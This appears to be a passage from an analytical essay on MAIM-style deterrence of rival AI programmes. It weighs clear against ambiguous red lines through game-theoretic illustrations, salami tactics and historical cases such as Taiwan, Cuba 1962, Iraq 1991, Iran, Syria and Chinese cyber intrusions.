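The rival in the illustration makes one choice, but a real programme advances in many steps, which allows salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term at least to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had induced his opponents to cut away ever-larger parts of their own party. Schelling later applied it to the Cold War.

Each slice is a *fait accompli*, a change made without the other side's consent. The other side must then accept it or face the losses and danger of trying to reverse it. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, describes how the Soviet Union might have taken West Berlin this way. The Red Army sends a division to keep order after some border clashes, then East Germany closes the road to the city and offers to supply the city itself. At each step the West has to decide whether this is the invasion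 it promised to resist, and it loses the city before it has decided.

According to *Salami Tactics*, a state should accept a fait accompli when retaliating would harm it more than the present and future losses it could expect to prevent. To add this to the illustration, suppose the threatening state loses 1 for every 0.01 of the rival's progress. It would lose 20 by attacking, which would stop further progress but not undo what the rival had already achieved. The rival has reached a clear line at 0.6 and now moves to 0.65.

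The threatening state loses only 5 from that step, so the step alone is not worth an attack. But if the rival kept going to 1, the total loss would be 40, twice the loss from attacking. If *q* is the chance that the rival will continue, an attack is worthwhile only when 5 + 35*q* is more than 20, which means *q* must exceed about 43%. A rival that keeps its opponent's suspicion below that level can take the step without being attacked.

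The threatening state also loses its opportunity to respond. Once the rival has reached 0.8, it can take at most another 20, and the state would lose at least that much by attacking. From then on the state has no reason to attack, even if it is certain the rival will go all the way. It would have done better to attack at the first slice, when the breach looked trivial.

AI may differ in this last respect. If the final steps are the most dangerous, so that the harm grows with *x*² rather than *x*, an attack remains worthwhile until the rival reaches about 0.89. The threatening state can therefore let more slices pass and still have reason to attack, although by then it may be unable to.

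A rival facing a clear line can advance openly up to the line and needs to slice only beyond it. The first slice past the line is recognisable as a breach, and everyone can see if the threatening state ignores it. When the line is unclear, no slice is recognisable as the breach. The rival also learns from each slice that draws no response. If it thought the line was between 0.4 and 0.8 and has reached 0.6 unharmed, it will now think the line is between 0.6 and 0.8. It will be tempted to treat the threatening state's silence as permission, even though that state may have failed to notice the advance.

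Schelling described how to probe a commitment safely, by "pretending the trespass was inadvertent or unauthorized if one meets resistance". An AI developer that met resistance could say that its model had turned out better at research than anyone expected, and that might well be true.

A red line is hardest to erode in small steps when it marks a difference in kind. Schelling used the example of poison gas. "No gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and when. "No AI research without people" sounds like the simple kind of rule, while "no more than 30% of research by machines" is clearly a matter of degree. But a laboratory could gradually erode even the simpler rule by keeping one scientist to approve every experiment its AI systems proposed, then giving her less and less time to read the proposals.

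*Salami Tactics* identifies five conditions that favour the method, and AI programmes seem to meet all of them. Retaliation would be dangerous, because the countries involved have nuclear weapons. Progress is hard to reverse, because developers can copy a model. Each step costs little, since a better model usually has customers. The state building the models can calm its rival's fears by pointing to their uses in medicine and business. It can also expect each model to help build the next. The paper studies territorial disputes, so it cannot show that states would behave the same way over AI, but the incentives look at least as strong.

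### Ambiguity about weapons, and about rules

Formal research on strategic ambiguity often concerns a different kind of ambiguity from the one in the AI debate. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) study a small country that leaves others unsure whether it has advanced weapons, and a big power that must decide whether to attack it. The small country can pay to develop weapons, though the attempt may fail, and can admit or refuse inspectors.

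A hypothetical example shows how doubt protects the small country. Suppose the big power would gain 20 by attacking, but would also lose 50 in the fighting if the country is armed. It would lose 10 by leaving an armed country alone. If *p* is the chance that the country is armed, attacking is worth 20 − 50*p* and waiting is worth −10*p*. The big power attacks only if *p* is below 50%. If it had only 8 to gain, a 20% chance that the country is armed would be enough to deter it.

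Baliga and Sjöström call such a big power an opportunist. It would attack an unarmed country, but would attack one it knew to be armed only if it feared that the country's leader was reckless. Doves would attack neither kind of country, and hawks would attack both. If inspectors always revealed the truth, an unarmed country would be exposed to the opportunist, so it would have a strong reason to arm. If it can keep secret whether it is armed, the opportunist's doubt gives it some of the protection that weapons would. In some conditions both countries are better off without inspections, even though the model assumes that inspectors are cheap and never make mistakes.

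A country that has weapons may choose not to reveal them, because the big power could take the announcement as a sign that the country's leader is reckless and would share the weapons with terrorists. But ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack a country that turns out to be armed, which they would not have done with better information. Ambiguity can therefore be good for the big power, because fewer countries arm, but bad for the small one.

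None of this shows that a vague red line deters. In this model, the country that fears an attack creates doubt about what weapons it has, whereas under MAIM the threatening state would create doubt about what it would do. The nearest AI equivalent to the model would be a country that left its rivals unsure whether it had AI-built cyberweapons, and so had less need to build them.

A closer match to the unclear trigger comes from law. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, consider companies that don't know exactly how much carelessness or pollution a court will allow. A company chooses a level *x*. A higher level brings it a larger benefit *B*(*x*) but does more harm *L*(*x*) to other people. If *x* turns out to be over the limit, the company must pay for all the harm. Writing *F*(*x*) for the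 chance that it is over the limit, its expected gain is

*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*)

Let *x*\* be the level that is best for society. If the company goes slightly beyond it, its expected gain changes at the rate

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*)

where the prime mark means the rate of change. The first term is positive and reflects the chance that the company will escape payment, which tempts it to go too far. The second term reflects the growing risk of having to pay for everything, which makes it hold back. Either can be larger, so uncertainty may produce too much caution or too little.

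The result changes if the company has to pay only for the harm it does beyond the limit. A small violation then brings a small penalty, the second term disappears, and uncertainty only makes the company less cautious than it should be.

This matters for MAIM because its escalation ladder starts with mild responses. In the first illustration, the rival lost 70 for any crossing. Suppose instead that it loses 2 for every 0.01 it goes past the line. With a clear line at 0.6, it stops there, because each further 0.01 would gain it 1 and lose it 2. If it thinks the line is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, it keeps going until there is an even chance that it has crossed, which also happens at 0.6. Ambiguity therefore produces no extra restraint, and half the time the rival suffers a response that a clear line would have avoided.

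Courts differ from governments in that a judge who fines a company does not risk a war with it, and companies can learn from other people's cases. But the mathematics applies wherever someone must choose how far to go without knowing the limit, and it gives no general reason to expect uncertainty to make people more careful.

### The dispute over MAIM's red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the criticism that MAIM cannot work without precise red lines. They think a recursion is already a usable line. They also see precise lines as only one way to influence a rival's sense of danger, and want governments to use strategic ambiguity and continuing communication as well.

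The main example given of an unclear red line is the possible nuclear response to a cyberattack, because American generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be. No rival seems willing to test the threshold, and no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid. This is consistent with successful deterrence, but a rival has little to gain by blacking out American cities in peacetime, whereas it might gain a great deal from superintelligence. A blackout is also a single, conspicuous event, so a rival can tell fairly well what to avoid even when the threat is vague.

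They also point out that law relies on deliberately vague terms such as "reasonable" and still constrains people. They consider tax law, which avoids such terms, particularly fragile. "Reasonable" is one of the terms Calfee and Craswell had in mind when they found that uncertainty could lead to too much compliance or too little. Vague laws can work, but courts have given "reasonable" much of its meaning by deciding many cases, whereas two governments facing a recursion might have only one case to learn from.

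Hendrycks and Khoja agree that some red lines are too vague to shape a rival's expectations, such as a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI". People use the term for very different levels of ability, so a rival could not tell which of its models would count. In the illustration, this is like a line that could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

One proposal is to start with ambiguous lines and refine them through detailed dialogue about how each state would respond to particular developments. This would make deterrence more reliable, but the rival would hold back less. If talks narrowed the rival's estimate of where the line lies from 0.4–0.8 to 0.5–0.7, the loss needed to deter it would fall from 60 to 50, but it would feel safe advancing to 0.5 instead of 0.4. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a state that is unsure how severe its rival thinks the threat is.

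If dialogue fails, Hendrycks and Khoja, like Delaney, would rely on mild early sabotage to show the rival where the line is. But a rival that expects a mild warning first has less reason to keep a safe distance from the line. It can advance until the warning comes and then stop, so ambiguity no longer gives the threatening state a safety margin.

The early responses could also cause the crisis they are meant to prevent. In a study of how states' opening moves affect the risk of violence, Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) report some indication that crises are most volatile in their early stages. Often neither side yet understands the other's red lines or how the other will perceive its actions. A cyberattack meant to signal a red line would come during this period.

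Delaney lists the lack of a clear line as a reason to doubt that China would act against an American AI project. The United States could slowly add computing capacity and lengthen its training runs without making a jump large enough to prompt a response. He counters with the example of Russian aircraft entering NATO countries' airspace. Nobody can say exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew it would face no response.

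The comparison suggests only that an unclear threat can moderate a rival's behaviour without stopping it, since Russian aircraft do sometimes enter NATO airspace. That may be enough for airspace, because an aircraft that turns back has gained little and the next intrusion starts from the same border. But AI progress accumulates, so a rival that advances a little each time it tests the threat will eventually have the capability the threat was meant to deny it.

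Even American policy towards Taiwan has an implicit red line at the start of a large-scale Chinese attack, as MIRI points out. This trigger is fairly clear, because China would know whether it had invaded, though it may be unsure whether the United States would fight. In the illustration, a clear trigger with an uncertain response still deterred when the chance of a response was 80%. MAIM would often lack a clear trigger.

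MIRI thinks uncertainty about AI could make governments cautious, because they would not want to gamble with unknown risks, but could equally lead them to assume the worst and act before they had to. The illustration assumes a rival that only compares average gains and losses. A more cautious government would stop at an unclear line even if *C* was somewhat below 60, while one that thought its survival depended on winning would stop only if the threat was much larger.

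Mazarr's objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is more basic. He expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps", arriving earlier in some fields than in others, so there would be no obvious threshold at which to attack. MAIM would then lock both countries into threatening war over ambiguous conditions. He would prefer them to formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes.

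A vague trigger would be hardest to avoid if AI advances gradually, which is also when it would work worst. If Mazarr is right that progress will come in a thousand steps, an unclear line would be most vulnerable to salami tactics, in which a rival advances by steps too small to provoke a response. Each step would also be less frightening, though, and the threat less necessary. Governments would have less need for ambiguity if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion would be a distinct and dangerous event, because they would have something fairly definite to forbid.

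### Being vague and not knowing

In the model of an unclear line, the threatening state knew where its line was. It would respond at 0.6, but let its rival think the line could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Such a state can choose how much to reveal. It can privately warn a rival that reaches 0.55. If it learns that the rival believes the line is between 0.6 and 1.0, it can correct the mistake before it causes harm.

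A state that doesn't know its own red line cannot tell a harmless misunderstanding from a dangerous one, and its diplomats cannot use talks to refine a position it does not have. Its officials may sincerely give the rival different hints. Its response may eventually depend on who is in office that week and how alarming the latest intelligence looks.

Suppose the government's decision is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, while the rival still believes the range is 0.4 to 0.8. With *C* at 70, the rival stops at 0.4, which is as much restraint as a carefully designed policy of ambiguity could have produced. The rival believes it is completely safe, but there is a one in six chance that the government will attack it.

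Ignorance is still a good reason not to announce a precise line. Nobody yet knows which capabilities would let a state disarm its rivals, and a government that committed itself to a numerical threshold now would probably regret it. But the government's uncertainty will not deter a rival unless the rival believes the government would act at some point.

The threatening state could decide privately what evidence would justify sabotage and what would justify a strike, while saying little in public. The assessment that Jacob Stokes urged American agencies to begin would be a start, but the agencies would have to agree on more than a phrase such as "fully automated research", since even Anthropic and a METR researcher disagreed about whether the company had reached its own written threshold.

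## How have clear and unclear red lines worked in practice?

Most real warnings are partly clear and partly vague. A government may name the forbidden act precisely but leave the punishment vague, or hint at a terrible punishment without defining the act. Historians can usually find out what a government said and what its rival did next, but they find it harder to show that the warning influenced the rival, especially when the rival did nothing.

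### Taiwan since 1979

When the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, it moved to end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress responded by passing the Taiwan Relations Act, in which it declared that any attempt to settle the island's future by force would be "of grave concern" to the United States. The act provides for arms sales to Taiwan but does not require American forces to fight.

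As the Atlantic Council explains, US ambiguity about defending Taiwan allows Washington to deter China from using force while reassuring it that the United States does not want to change Taiwan's status. A firm promise of protection might encourage a Taiwanese leader to declare independence, which could start the war that the promise was meant to prevent. This argument for ambiguity doesn't apply to threats against a rival's AI programme, because the state making them is not protecting a third party that it also needs to restrain.

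The policy was under the most strain in 1995 and 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and the crisis ended without an attack. According to Wang (2013), Washington then practised "dual deterrence", warning and reassuring both Beijing and Taipei. American officials therefore did not rely on ambiguity alone when they thought war was possible.

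China has never invaded Taiwan, but for much of the period since 1979 it lacked the ships and aircraft to do so. In 1996 it seems to have wanted to frighten Taiwanese voters before a presidential election rather than take the island. If so, American policy did not prevent an invasion that year, because China was not planning one.

As China's armed forces have grown, more Americans have called for "strategic clarity", meaning an explicit promise to defend Taiwan. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that ambiguity dates from a time when Washington and Beijing both considered the Soviet Union their main enemy. ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs. Clarity* lists further arguments, including that a carefully worded promise need not provoke China and that committed separatists are a small minority in Taiwan. On the other side, RUSI's *Why ‘Strategic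 Ambiguity’ Trumps ‘Strategic Clarity’ on Taiwan* points out that many American partners have used the ambiguity to avoid promising to join a war over Taiwan.

President Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time his officials insisted that the policy had not changed. People in Taiwan seem to have given more weight to Biden's statements than to those of his officials. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *The Risks of Ambiguity* describes a survey in which 62% of respondents thought that a president's public commitment to defend Taiwan made it more likely that the United States would do so. President Trump went back to refusing to say what he would do, and his administration's National Security Strategy of late 2025 kept the long-standing policy.

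Alastair Iain Johnston and three colleagues tried to test one part of this dispute with survey experiments on random samples of Taiwan's population in November 2019 and November 2020. They wanted to see whether a clear American commitment would change people's willingness to fight China or their support for independence. Reporting the results in War on the Rocks, they broadly favoured keeping the ambiguity, but a reply in the same publication argued that their own results supported clarity. Neither side could measure the effect on the leaders in Beijing, who matter most to deterrence.

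### The warning to Iraq in 1991

On 9 January 1991, about a week before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait began, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein. He said the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and that he would hold Saddam responsible for terrorism against the American-led coalition. Bush named these acts clearly but left the punishment vague, writing that Saddam and his country would "pay a terrible price" if he ordered any of them.

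Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, reconstructs the background to the letter. Bush had decided in December that he would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. His secretary of state, James Baker, still tried to give the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, the impression that Bush might. Baker was much more definite in telling Aziz that, if Iraq used chemical weapons, the United States would aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as liberate Kuwait.

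Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Its former head of military intelligence later said that Saddam had been convinced the United States would respond with nuclear weapons, and other Iraqi officials told UN inspectors much the same.

Sagan gives three reasons to doubt them. The claim might win Iraq sympathy as a victim of nuclear threats. Saddam could also tell his commanders that he had held back to spare the Iraqi people, which was more honourable than admitting that he feared for his own position. The strongest reason is that Iraqi forces set fire to oil fields across Kuwait and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks, even though Bush's letter had forbidden both.

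Iraq therefore showed restraint on one of the letter's three red lines and defied the other two, even though the letter attached the same vague penalty to all of them. Baker had linked the removal of the regime to the use of chemical weapons, so this more specific threat may have made the difference. But Saddam may also have expected chemical weapons to do him little good against well-equipped troops.

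Iraqi leaders seem to have taken the possibility of a nuclear attack seriously. According to the book chapter *Iraq versus the United States*, they considered what might make the United States less willing to use nuclear weapons, such as the destruction of oil or Iraqi chemical attacks on American allies. The ambiguity made them cautious, but part of their response was to prepare for a nuclear strike in case they had misjudged what would provoke one.

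Bush's officials had trouble keeping their threats equally vague. One American general told reporters that the reply to a chemical attack would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted he had made this up. Vice President Dan Quayle said he could not imagine Bush using nuclear weapons, then quickly added that no option was ruled out. If Saddam was following these statements, he could have found support for almost any conclusion about how America would respond. A government making deliberately vague threats over a rival's AI programme would have the same difficulty, because generals, diplomats and company executives would all be speaking in public.

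The bluff may also have been hard to repeat, because Bush, Baker and others revealed in their memoirs that they had never intended to use nuclear weapons. Sagan warns that later presidents might therefore feel they had to threaten more explicitly to be believed.

### Kennedy's warnings about Cuba, and the commitment trap

Sagan's main objection to hinting at nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack is that, if the enemy attacks anyway, a president may feel obliged to use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation for keeping promises. Sagan calls this a "commitment trap". That sense of obligation makes the threat credible, but it also makes nuclear use more likely if the threat fails to deter.

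Some invented numbers show how the trap could make things worse. Suppose that without a threat there is a 10% chance of a chemical attack, and a 5% chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons, so the chance of nuclear use is 0.5%. A threat cuts the chance of a chemical attack to 4% but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 30%, because the president now has a reputation to protect. The chance of nuclear use more than doubles, to 1.2%, even though a chemical attack is less than half as likely.

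His best historical evidence is the Cuban missile crisis. On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy said that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union stationed offensive missiles in Cuba. On 13 September he said that if Cuba became able to attack the United States, "the United States would act". Kennedy was fairly clear about what he would not accept but vague about how he would respond.

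Kennedy's warnings came too late to influence the original decision to put missiles in Cuba, which Khrushchev had approved months earlier and ships were already carrying out. Kennedy had not expected such a deployment and thought he would not have to enforce the line he had drawn. When American aircraft photographed the missile sites in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." But since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

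Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. After failing to deter the deployment, Kennedy had compelled the withdrawal, with concessions. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of recent scholarship, finds that historians now tend to describe the outcome as a lucky near-catastrophe rather than an American victory.

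The political scientist Dan Altman has identified eleven red lines in the crisis, and the two governments did not enforce all of them. Kennedy's statement of 4 September also mentioned organised Soviet combat forces, yet the Soviet Union sent about 41,000 troops to Cuba, far more than Washington realised at the time. It later withdrew most of them, but Altman thinks a quarrel between Khrushchev and the Cuban leader Fidel Castro had more to do with this than American threats did. A government may therefore take great risks to enforce one part of a warning but leave another part unenforced when it cannot clearly see violations.

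In *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited*, Rosendorf and colleagues tested whether the American public would create the trap that Sagan feared. They asked 1,001 American adults to read about a fictional president who learns that North Korea is about to launch a chemical attack. One group read that he made no threat, another that he made an ambiguous threat of an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table, and a third that he threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the story, North Korea then attacked, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president responded either with or without nuclear weapons.

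Respondents approved significantly less of a president who used other weapons after making an explicit nuclear threat. Their approval did not fall significantly when the threat had been ambiguous, and in that case they were more critical of a president who used nuclear weapons than of one who did not. In a follow-up experiment, respondents thought nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the ambiguous one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

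A president who can back down without penalty also has less reason to carry out the threat, and a well-informed rival would know that. The experiment measured how ordinary Americans reacted to a president who still struck back, but without nuclear weapons. It did not measure what presidents believe. Kennedy felt bound by warnings that never said what he would do, and a leader who had vaguely threatened a rival's AI programme might feel the same.

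### Israel's line on Iranian uranium

In a speech to the United Nations on 27 September 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cited Kennedy as an example to follow. "Red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war," he said, as quoted in TheBlaze's *Despite What the Obama Administration Says, Red Lines Are Helpful*. He left out that Khrushchev had crossed Kennedy's line and war had nearly followed.

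Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line across it with a marker. He said Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one bomb after further enrichment. Analysts put that amount at roughly 240 kilograms. He did not say what the response would be, but Israel had already bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and observers understood that he meant an attack.

Even this line confused some people. Michael Herzog, later Israel's ambassador in Washington, noted that the drawing was marked "90 percent". Many people thought this meant 90% of the way to a bomb, while others wondered whether it meant uranium enriched to 90%. Iranian officials presumably listened more carefully than the television audience did.

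Iran kept its stock of 20% uranium gas below that amount, partly by turning some of it into a form suitable for reactor fuel. Meanwhile it installed thousands more centrifuges, including a faster type that would have let it build a bomb sooner if it later decided to. In November 2013 an interim agreement with the United States and five other powers stopped Iran from producing 20% uranium, and it began to get rid of its existing stock.

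The National Interest's *Red Lines Can Help Address Iran’s Nuclear Escalation* treats this as evidence that Iran takes such limits seriously. Iran's behaviour fits that reading well, since it stopped just short of a clear line and put its effort into something the line did not cover. But Iran was also suffering from heavy sanctions and may have wanted to protect its chances of an agreement. It could comply with little sacrifice because it had another use for the uranium.

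Netanyahu had wanted Washington to draw a line too. Foreign Policy's *Red Lines in the Sand* quotes his appeal: "You have to place that red line before them now." President Obama was reluctant. Singh (2012) complained in *A Red Line Iran Would Take Seriously* that Obama had asked Israel for patience and told Iran only that "time is not unlimited".

Obama also had a red line, but it came at a later stage than Netanyahu's. Hymans and Gratias contrast Obama's position, that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, with Netanyahu's, that it must not get the capability to make one. They argue that Netanyahu's position implicitly treats enough enriched uranium as equivalent to a bomb. Supporters of AI deterrence face a similar choice between forbidding recursive AI self-improvement and forbidding the data centres that would make it possible.

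An exact red line can also suggest that everything else is permitted. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised American officials for singling out enrichment above 90% as the decisive sign. By mentioning no other signs, the officials seemed willing to tolerate work on warhead designs or the obstruction of inspectors.

Vaguer warnings worked no better in 2021. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021) quotes an American envoy saying the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear work came "too close for comfort". Iran was by then enriching uranium to 60%. According to the National Interest article, its author had suggested drawing lines at a return to 20% enrichment and at serious restrictions on inspectors. Washington drew neither, and within seven months Iran had passed both. 2012 looks better by comparison, though Iran also had a new grievance in 2021 because the United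 States had abandoned the 2015 agreement.

Lebovic argues that governments focus too much on measurable limits and too little on what the other side wants to achieve. A rival that only wants to keep the option of building a bomb may stop at a numerical limit that would not stop one determined to build it. The success of threats against AI programmes may depend just as heavily on whether the rival government wants better commercial software or military dominance.

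### Obama's line on Syrian chemical weapons

Obama was more willing to name a red line in Syria, where President Bashar al-Assad was fighting a rebellion. On 20 August 2012 he told reporters that it would be a red line if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" started moving around or being used. "That would change my calculus," he added. He made the kind of weapon clear, but not the quantity that would cross the line or how the United States would respond.

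Schelling's rule of "no gas" was simple because it left no room to argue about how much was allowed. Obama's red line for Syria was the movement or use of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, which reopened that argument. By June 2013 the American government had concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale several times. It promised the rebels more help but did not attack.

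On 21 August 2013, a year and a day after Obama's remark, a much larger sarin attack hit the suburbs of Damascus, killing 1,429 people by the US estimate. Obama prepared airstrikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and he asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty that bans them, and by the middle of 2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

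Critics regard Obama's decision not to strike Syria in 2013 as a failure of nerve. Senator John McCain blamed Obama's foreign policy for encouraging Russia's actions in Ukraine the following year. But an airstrike would probably have destroyed only a fraction of the chemical weapons that Syria surrendered. Altman suggests that a state that has just crossed a red line briefly fears retaliation, even if the other government will eventually decide against it. During that time, the threatening state can offer not to strike in exchange for a concession. He thinks this helps explain how Obama obtained so much without using force.

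The concession was incomplete. Syrian forces began using chlorine as a weapon in 2014, and in April 2017 they used sarin again. Three days later President Trump ordered a strike on a Syrian airbase with 59 cruise missiles, and American, British and French forces struck again after another attack in 2018. A government that called off a strike on a rival's AI laboratory in return for a promise to shut it down might likewise have to strike a few years later. AI developers can also hide copies of a model more easily than Syria could hide tonnes of chemicals.

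### Cyberattacks on American infrastructure

The unclear red line most like MAIM's in this debate is the level of damage at which the United States might answer a cyberattack with military force. Hendrycks and Khoja cite it as proof that a threat can work without a precise trigger. The first Trump administration wrote in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might consider using nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear attacks on infrastructure, but it did not say how much damage would count.

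Some evidence suggests that this ambiguity deters. Russian hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, so a lack of skill does not explain why they have not done the same to the United States. However, Russia was already fighting in Ukraine and had much less reason to expect serious retaliation of any kind there.

The threat has been much less effective at deterring actions short of a blackout. In February 2024 American security agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese state, a group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies. In some cases they had kept their access for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers' main aim was to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, rather than to spy. China denied responsibility.

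If the agencies are right, China has not crossed the unclear line but has made it easier to cross later. The United States removed the hackers from some of the equipment and urged companies to improve their security, but it did not use force. Each intrusion did little visible harm, and none was an obvious moment for a military response. This is how we would expect a rival to behave under the model of salami tactics.

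So the success that Hendrycks and Khoja describe is real but narrow. The American threat may have discouraged destructive attacks, which are immediately conspicuous, but it did not discourage preparations for them, which a victim may not notice for years. In AI, the preparations are the danger, because a state developing AI that had secretly made everything ready to start a recursion would already have achieved most of what the threatening state wanted to prevent.

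A more specific list did not solve the problem either. In June 2021 President Biden gave Russian President Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits to cyberattack. Within weeks, criminals linked to Russia attacked an American software company and, through it, hundreds of other businesses. Nobody showed that Putin had ordered the attack, which illustrates how a government can avoid responsibility for crossing a line, even a written one.

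### What larger studies have found

In 2017, Altman and Nicholas Miller identified four weaknesses that a rival can exploit in red lines in nuclear disputes: a line may be arbitrary, imprecise, impossible to verify or incomplete. An arbitrary line, such as a particular number of centrifuges, could just as well have been drawn slightly further on. An incomplete line forbids one route to a bomb but leaves another open.

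Israel's nuclear programme shows how a state can exploit an imprecise red line. In the 1960s Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In talks with Israel in November 1968, American officials took the word to include possessing them, but the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a weapon had not been introduced if it had been neither tested nor announced. On this reading, Israel could build a bomb and still claim to be keeping its promise. Governments might argue in the same way about whether an AI laboratory has "automated" its research.

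Altman and Miller caution that the rivals in their cases may have crossed weak lines for reasons unrelated to the lines' weakness, and might have crossed stronger ones as well.

Altman found that states usually take land by seizing it in a fait accompli rather than by threatening the owner until it gives the land up. He found only a few cases since 1918 in which one state took another's territory through repeated small gains, or salami tactics, including Germany in the 1930s and the disputes over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Such tactics may therefore be less common than their fame suggests. But even a small border move takes troops and attracts attention, whereas an AI programme advances through ordinary work.

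A dataset of threats to impose economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000 offers a larger sample. 74% of the threats specified what the target had to do, and these succeeded more often than the others. Only 47% specified the punishment. Altman considers this suggestive support for his conclusion from the Cuban crisis, where governments often combined a clear demand with a vague consequence. However, a government that knows exactly what it wants may also be asking for something easier to grant, which weakens the comparison between specific and vague demands.

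Clear wording may matter less than the politics behind it. In *Statements of Resolve*, McManus combined statistics on presidents' statements with case studies including the Cuban crisis and Vietnam. According to one reviewer's summary, foreign adversaries consider whether a president can follow through, taking into account his popularity and how hawkish the people who could block him are. Assad could see in 2013 that Obama was struggling to win over Congress. China would presumably look for the same signs before believing an American threat against its data centres.

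None of these studies compares clear and unclear military red lines under otherwise equal conditions. Such a comparison would be difficult because governments do not choose their wording at random. A government may be explicit because it cares strongly about the issue, in which case its rival might have held back however the line was worded. It may also be explicit because, like Kennedy in September 1962, it thinks nobody will cross the line.

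### Would a red line on AI have the same advantages?

The cases are hard to sort into clear and unclear red lines, because the lines were often clear about either the forbidden act or the response, but not both.

| Case | Forbidden act | Threatened response | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan since 1979 | Fairly clear | Unclear | Has not invaded |
| Iraq, 1991 | Clear | Removal of the regime for chemical attacks, otherwise unclear | Avoided chemical attacks, but burned oil fields and ordered terrorism |
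| Cuba, 1962 | Clear for missiles | Unclear | Had already begun the deployment, then withdrew it |
| Iran, 2012 | Clear | Fairly clear | Stayed below the limit and added centrifuges |
| Syria, 2012–13 | Clear in kind, unclear in quantity | Unclear | Crossed the line, then gave up its declared weapons |
| American infrastructure | Unclear | Unclear | Entered networks without causing a blackout |

Rivals mostly held back from discrete, easily seen acts, such as an invasion, a chemical attack on American troops or a blackout. They went furthest when they could move gradually or out of sight, as Syria did with small sarin attacks and China apparently did inside American networks. A recursion would probably also begin gradually and be hard to see from outside.

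The threatening state's interest was also obvious in the strongest cases. Khrushchev understood why missiles 90 miles from Florida worried Kennedy. A government that threatened war over the automation of AI research would have to explain why it was so concerned, because other countries do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. That might change after a serious accident or a striking military use of AI.

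Some of these states also lost very little by holding back, as when Iran turned its uranium into fuel. But a state that gave up a recursion might believe it was giving up the most valuable technology in history.

Avoiding one of Altman and Miller's four weaknesses can also expose an AI red line to another. "No AI research without people" is not arbitrary, since it marks a difference in kind, but an outsider can hardly verify it. A limit on the number of chips at one site is easier to verify, but any particular number would be arbitrary. The limit would also be incomplete, because a rival could spread its chips across several sites or improve its algorithms.

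Kennedy, Bush and the American governments that dealt with Taiwan were all clearer about what they opposed than about what they would do in response. MAIM's supporters propose nearly the reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, while Hendrycks and Khoja would accept ambiguous red lines as a starting point. None of these six cases combined a well-explained response with an unclear trigger, so they offer no direct evidence that this combination would work.

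## Would standing threats make war more or less likely?

A threat that restrained a rival for years could still start a war if it failed once. Without threats, though, the United States and China would probably keep racing, and a government that thought it was losing might attack anyway. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is over which of these situations is more dangerous.

### A "hair-trigger balance of AI terror"

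Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr at RAND warned that MAIM could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase that Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Because neither side would know when the other's programme had become dangerous, each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw.

A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its best work, spread it across many sites and finish it sooner. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent one, so hurrying might remove the threat. These precautions look to the rival like preparations for a bid for dominance, which gives it a reason to attack before they are complete.

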